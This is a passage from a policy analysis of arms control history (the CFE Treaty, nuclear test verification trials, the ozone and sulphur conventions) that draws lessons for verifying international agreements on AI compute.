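NATO also tried to write confidence-building measures into the treaty itself, with much less success. It proposed that states give 42 days' notice, the notice period used in the Stockholm Document, before calling up 40,000 or more reservists, and that no state hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops or 800 tanks more than once in two years. Darilek recounts that the parties dropped these constraints, partly because they ran out of time and partly because the Soviet threat was receding. A similar restriction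 on exercises went instead into the 1992 version of the Vienna Document, the politically binding successor to the Stockholm Document. Darilek infers that officials would rather cut their forces than accept restrictions on what they could do with them. This episode does not fit the view of advocates of a step-by-step approach, who tend to see every confidence-building measure as a lower step than any limit on forces.

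The archives also show that some governments had the sequence in mind. In February 1986 the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, told his European colleagues that American and Soviet cuts in nuclear weapons would make Soviet superiority in conventional forces matter more. He thought this might require the second phase of the French plan. In July a Soviet deputy foreign minister indicated in Washington that Moscow was willing to move on to that phase. These records make it harder to dismiss the order of events as coincidence, but they do not show that Moscow accepted limits because the first phase had gone well, since the Stockholm Document did not yet exist in July 1986.

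### Gorbachev's reasons

Gorbachev proposed large cuts in conventional forces on 18 April 1986, five months before the Stockholm conference ended, so its success cannot have given him the idea. His plan already covered the area from the Atlantic to the Urals and accepted on-site verification. In June the Warsaw Pact added figures, proposing that NATO and the Pact cut 100,000 to 150,000 personnel within a year or two and that reductions reach 25 per cent by the 1990s. Even earlier, in October 1985, Gorbachev had told French parliamentarians that the Soviet Union was ready to withdraw more troops from Central Europe than the Americans.

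Wilcox traces the idea to the Soviet economy. Growth had been falling for fifteen years, and much of the Soviet elite blamed military spending. Cuts would save money directly, and a calmer Europe would allow further savings. But Gorbachev also needed others to believe him. In 1987 the Communist Party's Central Committee acknowledged internally that the Warsaw Pact had understated its troop numbers and that this was a main reason for the deadlock in the force-reduction talks. In November 1988 he warned the Politburo that if the government published what it really spent on its forces, "all our new thinking and our new foreign policy will go to hell".

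A month later, at the United Nations, he announced that six tank divisions and 50,000 men would leave Central Europe, whatever NATO did. Andrei Grachev, one of his advisers, later wrote that one purpose was to remove a superiority Moscow had never admitted before the new talks began.

American intelligence assessments offer some evidence that Soviet troop withdrawals did more than confidence-building to change American views of Soviet intentions. If confidence-building had changed those views, they should have improved after Stockholm. Yet in October 1986, a month after the conference ended, the US national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union circulated a paper entitled *Soviet Grand Deception and Other Games*. Three years later the US National Intelligence Council judged the withdrawals genuine, and in 1990 it called the Soviet position in the CFE talks one of the most convincing signs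 that Moscow's military doctrine had turned defensive. The officer's scepticism was not necessarily the government's view, and the observers' visits of 1987 may have softened opinion in the meantime. Still, the change is consistent with Kydd's model of reassurance, in which a rival learns more from an act that a hostile state would be reluctant to take. A state planning an attack could more easily admit observers to an exercise than remove six tank divisions.

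The collapse of the Warsaw Pact, the other half of the rival explanation, fits the dates less well. The mandate for the talks dates from January 1989, and negotiators had been at work for eight months when the Berlin Wall fell in November, so the fall of the communist governments cannot explain why the talks began. Lachowski is more cautious about confidence-building in his book than in his article with Rotfeld. He allows that it may have been a catalyst but credits the treaty to political change and to the revolutions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

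The collapse of the Warsaw Pact does help to explain how the CFE talks ended. In June 1990 Hungary's parliament voted 232 to 0 to begin negotiating the country's exit from the Pact. In August the Soviet negotiator, Grinevsky, proposed that a single state be allowed to hold 40 per cent of the permitted equipment. Four Soviet allies attacked him for it, and the figure came down to about a third. Soviet troops were by then leaving Eastern Europe, so the treaty partly recorded cuts that would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues judge an agreement by how far it changes what states would otherwise do. By that standard, the treaty was shallower than it appears from its numbers.

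### The talks that began with limits

The force-reduction talks allow a comparison, because their participants tried to agree on limits directly. Delegates from the two alliances met in Vienna for 47 rounds from 1973 to February 1989 and never reached an agreement. They disagreed mainly over what counted as a fair cut. The Warsaw Pact first proposed that each side remove 20,000 troops and that every country then cut its forces by 5 and then by 10 per cent. NATO wanted the two sides to finish with equal numbers.

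The Federation of American Scientists account gives 1986 totals of 3.67 million troops for NATO and 5.34 million for the Warsaw Pact, although these cover the whole of Europe and the talks dealt only with its centre. A cut of 20,000 on each side would have left the gap of about 1.67 million unchanged, and equal percentage cuts would have preserved the Pact's 46 per cent advantage. To come down to NATO's level, the Pact would have had to cut 31 per cent of its troops while NATO cut none. The Soviet Union denied that there was any imbalance, and the United States saw no satisfactory way to verify troop cuts.

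This record is evidence against the idea that governments could simply have skipped the soft steps, because the same rivals tried to agree on limits throughout the 1970s and early 1980s and failed. It is also evidence against a simple version of the substitute view, since they kept both negotiations going. If anything, the talks on limits served as the soft measure here. American intelligence concluded in 1973 that the Soviet leaders' overriding interest was in détente, the relaxation of tension with the West, rather than in reducing forces. A government can attend a negotiation on binding limits for much the same reasons it attends a dialogue.

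The comparison cannot show that the soft steps made the difference. By 1986 the Helsinki measures had been in place for eleven years without visibly helping to break the deadlock over troop cuts. Negotiations on inspection and on reductions both advanced within the same few months, after the Soviet leadership had changed its policy, as one would expect if both had the same cause. The two sets of talks also differed in more than method. The force-reduction talks excluded Soviet territory, France took no part in them, and their task was harder from the start. A promise to announce military exercises would probably have outlasted an attempt to cut armies even if neither had influenced the other.

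Darilek finds "no clear, direct connection" between the confidence-building agreements and the treaty, and ties the reductions to political revolution in the East, but he also finds it hard to imagine the reductions coming first. Both findings seem right. Gorbachev's change of policy best explains why there was a treaty. The earlier measures help to explain its form, and perhaps why 23 states could complete it in twenty months. If negotiators had first had to argue about the zone and the right to inspect, they might not have finished before the Soviet Union ceased to exist in December 1991. On this reading, Stockholm was a stepping stone, but it was useful only because the Soviet government had already decided to accept reductions.

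### How the treaty came apart

Parts of the Soviet military were working around the treaty before it was signed. In October 1990 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, complained that the armed forces had repainted hundreds of aircraft in navy colours and transferred them to the navy, whose forces Moscow regarded as outside the talks. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, confirmed the transfer and said he hoped to force the Americans to negotiate about naval forces. The declaration on naval aircraft was the compromise that followed.

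The Soviet Union never ratified the treaty, but Russia did in July 1992. Wilcox argues that for some years it served Moscow well as an orderly way to shrink the Soviet army and divide it among the new states. But the treaty set ceilings for two groups of countries, and one of the groups no longer existed. Once the successor states had divided the Soviet quota, Russia was allowed fewer tanks and armoured vehicles than it wanted in the north and in the south, towards the Caucasus. The parties redrew the zones there in 1996 and agreed on an adapted treaty in 1999. The adapted treaty never took effect because the United States and its allies would not ratify it until Russia met its commitments to Georgia and Moldova. Meanwhile, NATO admitted countries near Russia and on its border, which the original treaty could not prevent.

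Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007, abandoned the treaty in practice in 2015 and formally withdrew in 2023. It blamed NATO enlargement and American missile defences in Eastern Europe. Wilcox takes these grievances seriously but argues that Russia ultimately left because it wanted to dominate its neighbours, increasingly by stationing and using troops there. Gorbachev had accepted the treaty's ceilings because he wanted a smaller army and a quieter border, but his successors came to want the freedom to deploy troops, which the ceilings restricted.

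Neither legal force nor inspection could hold Russia to the treaty at that point. Inspectors can deter a government that wants to cheat while remaining a party, but Russia stopped taking part. The soft measures lasted longer on paper, and the CSCE's successor issued a new version of the Vienna Document in 2011, four years after the suspension. According to the OSCE article, however, exercises and flights close to borders later reached levels unknown since the Cold War. The treaty had still operated for fifteen years, during which the armies it covered shrank under inspection. Its best chance of lasting longer was the adapted version, which set limits for each country instead of each bloc. The parties agreed on that text while Russia still wanted limits, but had not ratified it by the time Russia lost interest in them.

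## Did joint verification trials lead to verified treaties?

In a joint verification trial, rivals test a way of checking before either has to rely on it, whereas the officers who inspected exercises under the Stockholm Document already had a right to be there. The United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, and a treaty that entered into force in 1990 included a method they had tried there. Other trials worked about as well, but no treaty has used their results.

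### The dispute over 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, prohibited underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that Nixon first proposed 100 kilotons and that the figure rose because his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Neither country ratified the treaty for 16 years, but from 1976 both said they were observing the limit.

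Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield in two steps. They average the strength of the waves recorded at many stations to get a magnitude, *M*, and then convert it with the formula *M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + *b*, where *q* is the yield in kilotons, *A* and *B* are constants fitted to past explosions of known size, and *b* corrects for the rock under the test site. The American constants came from tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them less, so the same explosion looks larger. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

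In 1977 a US Air Force review panel accepted that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed correcting for the rock, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the yields. Soviet tests near the limit then looked like violations, and from 1981 the US government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" breaches. British seismologists, who allowed more fully for the rock, arrived at lower yields. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation in 1974, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the British estimates eventually prevailed, though nobody outside Russia yet knows whether some tests slightly exceeded the limit. The Senate Intelligence Committee similarly ruled out any major violation and considered the record consistent with either full compliance or a few slight breaches, according to findings its chairman presented to the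 Senate (Boren, 1990, *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Report on U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance*).

Random error also complicated the argument. American officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of registering as 150 or less, and the same chance of registering as more than 600. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests both registering as legal was about one in 1,600.

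An error in the rock correction, by contrast, shifts every estimate in the same direction, so averaging more measurements doesn't remove it. To settle the correction, the Americans needed the true yields of some Soviet explosions. The 1974 protocol provided for an exchange of this information, but only on ratification, and senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the measurements. A trial offered a way to get the yields before ratification.

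### Two ways to measure an explosion

Ronald Reagan's administration wanted to replace distant seismic stations with an on-site technique called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, so they can work out the wave's speed from how fast the cable shortens, and then calculate the yield. The administration claimed accuracy to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. However, Van der Vink and Paine report that a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons when the yield is near 150.

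Combining different kinds of seismic wave could also make yield estimates more accurate. If *n* independent kinds each give an estimate accurate to within a factor *K*, the combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of *K* raised to the power 1/√*n*. With *K* = 2, using two kinds of wave reduces the factor to about 1.6, and using three reduces it to about 1.5. With three, the 95 per cent range for a 150-kiloton test is roughly 100 to 225 kilotons. Stations inside the Soviet Union would record the weaker waves more clearly, and calibrating with tests of known yield would remove much of the error caused by differences in rock. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic monitoring.

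The two methods differed more in what they could verify. CORRTEX works only if the host announces a test and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it can check a limit on the size of declared tests but cannot find secret ones. Seismic stations can do both. A government that chose CORRTEX therefore chose a method that could not verify a complete test ban.

### American instruments in Kazakhstan

Private scientists reached the Soviet test site first. In October 1985 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told an American colleague, Frank von Hippel, that Moscow would let foreigners place seismometers around the site. Cochran, a physicist at the private environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), was already proposing stations around both countries' sites. The NRDC signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported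 that the first Western monitoring station was in place by mid-July, with about a dozen instruments. Two more stations followed. In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three chemical explosions nearby to test how sensitive the stations were.

*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) argues that physicists made an important contribution to arms control in these years. The stations showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign instruments near its most secret explosions. But Gorbachev had already begun to change Soviet policy on secrecy, and the first station went up within weeks of the Politburo meeting where he supported inspection for the Stockholm conference. The project was probably more a result of the policy change than a cause of it.

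Washington was slower to use the opening. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea while criticising seismologists for having no data from Soviet territory. In 1988 American universities and the Geological Survey arranged a joint programme with the Soviet Academy, with plans for about 20 stations.

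### The Joint Verification Experiment

In September 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed in principle to hold a joint experiment, but not on which method to use. On 9 December, the day after the INF Treaty was signed, they agreed to allow both methods. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, each side could measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site, and the governments would write any method that proved accurate into the verification of the 1974 treaty and its 1976 companion on peaceful nuclear explosions.

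The first explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. CORRTEX, the method Washington preferred, measured 155 to 163 kilotons, according to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine. That appeared to put the United States over the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS, which was hardly neutral, reported that distant seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. The readings do not conflict, because a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3 could return anything from about 108 to 182 kilotons for a true yield of 140. The State Department declared the explosion within the limit. In effect, it accepted for a US test the argument it had rejected for Soviet ones, that a reading above 150 kilotons does not prove a violation.

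American scientists measured an explosion in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The United States refused to publish the explosion's yield, although van der Vink and Paine say Moscow had agreed to publish it. Ifft reports that both sides were satisfied and more confident that they could verify the treaty.

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990. The protocols required each side to announce every test. The other side could use CORRTEX on tests above 50 kilotons, inspect tests above 35 kilotons on site, and collect data on specified tests from three seismic stations in the testing country. The Senate approved the two treaties unanimously on 25 September. Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 562* records the vote on the companion treaty as 98 to 0. Both treaties entered into force on 11 December.

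The path from trial to treaty is therefore well documented. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* says that the confidence built at the two sites made ratification possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the personal contact between the two countries' physicists mattered more than the procedures. But the Senate committee credited better American analysis as well as the new inspection rights. In November 1987, the American negotiator Robert Barker said that the treaties could go to the Senate within six months if Moscow accepted CORRTEX (Los Angeles Times, 1987). His remark suggests that Washington mainly needed Soviet consent to CORRTEX, which the trial helped to obtain. The protocols still took far longer than he expected.

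The limit was also easy to accept by 1990. Both countries had tested large designs before 1976, and the director of an American weapons laboratory told senators that those tests had provided enough data to certify the next generation of warheads. Between 1976 and ratification, the two countries conducted roughly 500 underground explosions. By the measure of depth that Downs and colleagues propose, the treaty changed little. The inspectors also had little to do, because both countries soon stopped testing. Soviet teams monitored two American explosions, and the Americans never monitored a Soviet one under the protocol.

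### Did the trial delay a complete ban?

Van der Vink and Paine contend that the experiment was partly a diversion. Since August 1985 Gorbachev had offered to stop all testing if the United States would do the same. Reagan proposed instead to fix verification of the old treaties first and then negotiate further limits step by step. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in September 1988 that some officials saw the limitations of CORRTEX as an advantage. They reasoned that the longer governments spent on it, the easier it would be "to stave off demands for the more constraining comprehensive test ban". White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same.

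Statements like these are rare in arguments about substitution, which usually rest on guesses about what officials wanted. They were reported by critics with a stake in the matter, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council and van der Vink for a seismology consortium. But the Bush administration's conduct suggests the same thing. When it sent the treaties to the Senate, it said it could consider further restrictions on testing only after a period of implementation, whose length it did not specify.

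Even if the experiment was meant to delay a complete ban, it may not have done so. The Reagan administration had already abandoned talks on a complete ban and would probably not have signed one even if the experiment had never taken place. Congress imposed a moratorium on testing in 1992, and negotiations on a complete ban opened in 1994, so any delay probably lasted only a few years. Supporters of testing had worried instead that ratifying the threshold treaty would lead to a complete ban. Ifft judges that both sides were partly right. The experiment helped produce a verified limit on large explosions, but it also gave opponents of a complete ban an alternative to offer.

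### Twenty years of seismic trials

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, took longer to prepare technically. In 1976, the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could jointly detect and identify seismic events. The group worked for 18 years before formal treaty negotiations began. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the history from that mandate to the treaty's monitoring system.

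It held three large trials. In the first, in 1984, countries mainly exchanged short summaries of what their stations had recorded, such as arrival times and amplitudes. The second, agreed in 1987, also tested the exchange of complete wave recordings. A report to the Conference on Disarmament lists 32 countries whose experts had contributed national studies, including both superpowers, China, India and Pakistan. The third was a rehearsal for a working system. *GSETT 3* (Ringdal, 1994) describes plans to collect, distribute and process data rapidly under realistic conditions. Full operation began on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were still drafting the treaty.

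The treaty's seismic network has the same structure as the third trial's. Fifty primary stations send data continuously, another 120 supply recordings on request, and an international data centre analyses the data. Treaty negotiators also adopted sensors for radioactive particles, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air. Ringdal (1996) considered seismic monitoring the most mature of the four technologies and credited much of that to the expert group. The other three had no comparable history of trials. Long preparation gave the treaty a better seismic system, but governments that wanted a ban were willing to adopt methods that had been tested less.

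The trials also did not bring every participant into the treaty. India and Pakistan never signed it, and the United States and China signed but did not ratify it. All four are among the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect, so it is not in force and no state can demand an on-site inspection under it. The sensors still operate and have detected North Korea's nuclear tests.

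### Practice for the missile treaties

In the INF Treaty the binding limit came first. The two governments exchanged data on their missiles and sites, and in July and August 1988 each sent inspectors to check the other's figures. These visits overlapped with the Nevada experiment, so it is difficult to say how much the visits or the experiment built trust.

They also gave both sides experience for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), then under negotiation. American monitors stationed at the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty later did the same job under START. In September 1989 the two foreign ministers agreed to try out some START measures before the treaty text was finished. Each side showed the other how inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without seeing their design, and the treaty of July 1991 provided for inspections of that kind.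 As with the nuclear explosions, the trial answered a practical question that had already come up in drafting a treaty the negotiators intended to complete.

### Methods that no treaty used

START negotiators had more trouble with nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The US Navy's policy was to neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, and the United States resisted inspections at sea. On 5 July 1989, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences tried to show that such inspections could work. They placed a portable gamma-ray detector on a launch tube of the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta, and found the signatures of uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The instrument could probably have identified both from four metres away without revealing details of the warhead's design. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009)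 describes how a Soviet team also detected the warhead with a neutron detector carried by helicopter.

The test was easier than a real inspection would be, because the launcher stood unshielded above the deck. But technical doubts were not the deciding reason START left these missiles outside its limits. Each government instead made a non-binding declaration that it would deploy no more than 880 of them, with no inspections.

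The Trilateral Initiative had much stronger official support. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began working out how the agency could monitor plutonium and uranium removed from weapons without learning anything secret about the weapons. They developed an "information barrier", in which a detector measures a sealed container and a shielded computer compares the result with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The inspector sees only a green or red light. Mikhailov, by then Russia's atomic energy minister, helped to launch the work, so personal ties from 1988 survived at a high level. The three parties declared their task complete in 2002, after both countries had changed presidents. They had built prototypes and largely drafted a model agreement, but neither government placed material under it.

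In 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway began studying how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that another had dismantled a warhead, without learning how to build one. They jointly designed an information barrier and rehearsed inspections, using a harmless radioactive source in place of plutonium. Norway played a fictional nuclear power and Britain played the inspecting country. Both countries learned a good deal about inspectors' access to secret sites, but no treaty has yet required anyone to verify the dismantling of a warhead.

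### What separated the two groups

| Trial | Treaty text at the start | Who took part | What became of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Signed, unratified | Both governments | In the 1990 protocol |
| Group of Scientific Experts, from 1976 | None | Experts from rival states | In the 1996 test ban, which is not in force |
| START trials, from 1989 | Under negotiation | Both governments | In the 1991 treaty |
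| Black Sea, 1989 | Under negotiation | Soviet Academy and a private American group | Unused by any treaty |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | None | Two governments and the IAEA | Unused by any treaty |
| UK-Norway, from 2007 | None | Two friendly governments | Unused by any treaty |

An existing treaty text helps by specifying what engineers have to measure and how accurately, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The seismic experts worked for years without one, and the Black Sea team could not get its method adopted even though a treaty was under negotiation. The attitudes of the governments that had to sign explain more. In December 1987, Washington and Moscow both promised to use any method that proved accurate. Washington made no such promise about warheads on ships, because it did not want the inspections that a good result would have supported.

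If this explanation is right, the trials deserve less credit. Perhaps only governments that have already decided to agree will promise to use the results, in which case the promise follows from that decision. Trials still appear to have made agreements easier to complete, and they can expose an insincere objection. If a government rejects a limit on the grounds that nobody can verify it, a successful trial forces it to accept the limit or find another reason. The seismic case is also a reason not to call an unused method a failure too early. In 1990 the expert group had produced good methods but no treaty, which is also true of the Trilateral Initiative today.

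### How far has AI reached?

Most joint work on AI so far has tested models rather than compliance with agreements. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced systems, published the results of a joint test they had run on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In 2025 a wider network of institutes compared their methods for testing AI agents. These exercises help governments agree on measurements, but the developers cooperated, and China was not a founding member of the network. A rival state would also need proof that the model tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat this as a central difficulty and warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state to provide that proof.

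Checking what a country does with its chips is harder. Scher and Thiergart concluded that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres and installing cameras at once if governments let them in, but that the great majority of methods needed years of research. Baker, Kulp and colleagues surveyed the field in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025), drawing on 18 expert interviews. They considered rules on activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for months and identified six sources of evidence.

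| Source of evidence | How it would work | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their own activity | Some features in use, but not secure enough against a hostile state |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Taps and analysis still to be developed |
| Physical sensors | Power meters help estimate total activity, and trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Trusted computers still to be built, and faked records hard to detect |
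| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready to set up, but of uncertain effect |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Possible now, but staff may lie |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own agents and intercepts | Possible now, but hard for others to verify |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could eventually combine these methods into a reliable system. For now, they judge that a determined state could probably circumvent the technical methods, and they call for pilot programmes and for experts to try to defeat the designs. As Washington and Beijing have described them, the dialogue and incident channel they announced in 2026 do not include a trial of any of these methods. Even under the proposals for a jointly verifiable data centre, work would start without a treaty text or a promise to use the results.

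The seismic group in its first years is therefore the closest parallel among the earlier trials, but AI has two disadvantages by comparison. The seismic group included the main rivals from the start. Its subject also changed slowly, since rock carried seismic waves the same way in 1996 as in 1976, whereas AI developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres, perhaps with around 5,000 chips, to catch a state hiding a large run this way. A verification method developed twenty years before a treaty may no longer fit the technology by the time the treaty is agreed.

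The choice of method could matter as much for AI as it did with CORRTEX. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking the declared use of chips from finding undeclared chips. A trial at one declared data centre would help only with the first task, and a government that disliked broad limits might prefer it for that reason. To prepare for a cap on training compute, a trial would also have to test whether inspectors could trace chips from the factory and notice if any went missing.

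## When did framework conventions grow binding limits?

Governments that choose a framework convention sign a binding treaty first and set numerical limits later, unlike those that start with a verification trial. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) lists three kinds of clause that such a treaty normally contains. Some clauses state its aims. Others oblige members to take "measures" or develop policies towards those aims, which binds them without specifying much. The rest set up a secretariat and a regular conference of the parties, where members review progress and negotiate protocols, the separate treaties that contain the limits. Usually only members of the framework can join a protocol, and joining is optional.

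A framework is therefore not a soft measure in the legal sense, but it raises the same question of whether an easy agreement leads to a demanding one. Environmental conventions of 1979, 1985 and 1992 had three different outcomes.

### Sulphur over Europe

In the late 1960s the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued that sulphur from other countries' coal and oil was acidifying Scandinavian lakes. Eastern and Western governments concluded the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979 as an offshoot of the Helsinki process. Because Britain and West Germany, both large emitters, resisted limits, the convention required governments only to try to reduce air pollution gradually, as far as possible.

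Its most useful part was a shared monitoring programme, EMEP. Stations across Europe measured sulphur in air and rain, and modellers combined the readings with weather records and emissions data to estimate where each country's sulphur landed. Suppose country A emits 100 units, a fifth of which falls on country B, while B emits 50 units, half of which falls at home. B then receives 20 + 25, or 45 units. This drops to 37.5 if B alone cuts its emissions by 30 per cent, and to 31.5 if both countries do. Governments could use such estimates to see how much they depended on their neighbours.

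In 1985, 21 states signed a protocol in Helsinki that committed them to cut sulphur by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. They could cut either their total emissions or the amount crossing their borders. The second option suited the Soviet Union, which could comply by cutting emissions near its western frontier. A limit on cross-border sulphur was workable only because EMEP's monitoring could estimate the flow.

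Some governments had domestic reasons to want a limit on sulphur emissions. West Germany changed sides in 1982, after reports that its own forests were dying. It soon imposed strict controls on its power stations, which gave it a reason to want its neighbours to bear similar costs. France was already replacing oil and coal with nuclear power. In March 1984, before any protocol existed, ten countries meeting in Ottawa committed themselves to a 30 per cent cut, and then pressed others to follow. The figure was a round number, not an estimate of what lakes or forests could tolerate. By 1993 all the parties had met it and together they had cut emissions by more than half, which suggests that many had promised less than they would have done anyway. Britain, Poland and the United States stayed out. Britain complained, among other things, that a 1980 baseline gave it no credit for earlier reductions.

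Monitoring mattered more in the second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994. Negotiators started from critical loads, meaning the amount of pollution an ecosystem can absorb without lasting damage. They used a computer model to combine these with EMEP's estimates and each country's clean-up costs, which produced a separate ceiling for each government. Britain joined this time and accepted an 80 per cent cut by 2010. But European Community law already required cuts from British power stations, and the country's newly privatised electricity companies were switching from coal to gas.

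Verification was light by the standards of arms control. Each government calculated and reported its own emissions, and the stations provided only a rough check on the totals.

### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. When governments met in Vienna in March 1985, each side favoured a rule it already complied with. The United States and its allies wanted a similar ban everywhere, while the European Community proposed a cap on production capacity that would have left its factories room to grow. The resulting Vienna Convention provided for research and exchange of information but set no limits. Delegates also resolved to keep negotiating and aim for a protocol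 by 1987. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 covered five CFCs and three halons, gases used in fire extinguishers. It weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone compared with CFC-11. For example, a country that used 100 tonnes of CFC-12 (weight 1) and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 (weight 0.8) in 1986 had a baseline of 100 + 40, or 140. The protocol required countries to freeze consumption at the baseline, then cut it to 80 per cent of the baseline, and to half from mid-1998. This country could meet its final limit of 70 by keeping 70 tonnes of CFC-12 and giving up CFC-113, or with any other mix within the limit that suited its industry. The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials can calculate it from factory and customs records.

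That arithmetic was feasible because few companies made the chemicals. DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's CFCs. American manufacturers, which had already lost most of the spray market, expected both to face further domestic rules and to sell the substitutes, so in 1986 they backed international controls that would bind their foreign competitors too.

The balance of costs and benefits was unusually favourable. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the country about $21 billion, and that the benefits would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country took part. A government with payoffs like these doesn't face the security dilemma, because restraint is its best choice whatever its rivals do.

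Other governments needed more persuasion. Under the Montreal Protocol, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside it, so countries that stayed out would lose customers. Developing countries with low consumption received a ten-year delay, and from 1990 a fund paid their extra costs of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Scientific findings probably did more to tighten the Montreal Protocol's limits than to produce the first ones. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole alarmed the public, but researchers still disagreed about its cause when delegates signed the protocol. Stronger evidence that CFCs were responsible followed within months, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making them. The Vienna Convention mainly contributed a commitment to keep negotiating, which led to workshops in 1986 where officials,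 scientists and companies compared projections before the formal bargaining began.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

Most treaties change by amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol also has a faster procedure, called adjustment (Article 2(9)), for chemicals it already controls.

1. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years.
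2. A party proposes a stricter schedule, and the secretariat circulates it at least six months before the meeting that will decide.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds every party six months after formal notification, without ratification.

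In 1990 the parties turned the 50 per cent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. Both changes were adjustments, whereas adding a new chemical still requires an amendment. Governments amended the treaty at Kigali in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which many manufacturers had adopted as substitutes, because these chemicals warm the climate.

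In practice the parties have adjusted by consensus, so the vote serves mainly as a threat. A government cannot opt out of an adjustment and remain a party. Governments probably accepted such a strong procedure because substitutes kept arriving sooner and at lower prices than they expected.

Governments' reports under the Montreal Protocol can still be wrong. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, although governments were reporting almost no production. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The parties were lucky to have these stations, which belonged to research networks outside the protocol's reporting system. A hidden AI training run would not leave a similar trace in the air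 for neighbouring countries to detect.

### Climate

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change required its parties to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Industrialised countries also accepted the aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, which the United States had insisted should not be binding. In 1995 the parties concluded that this was inadequate and agreed to negotiate binding targets for the industrialised countries alone.

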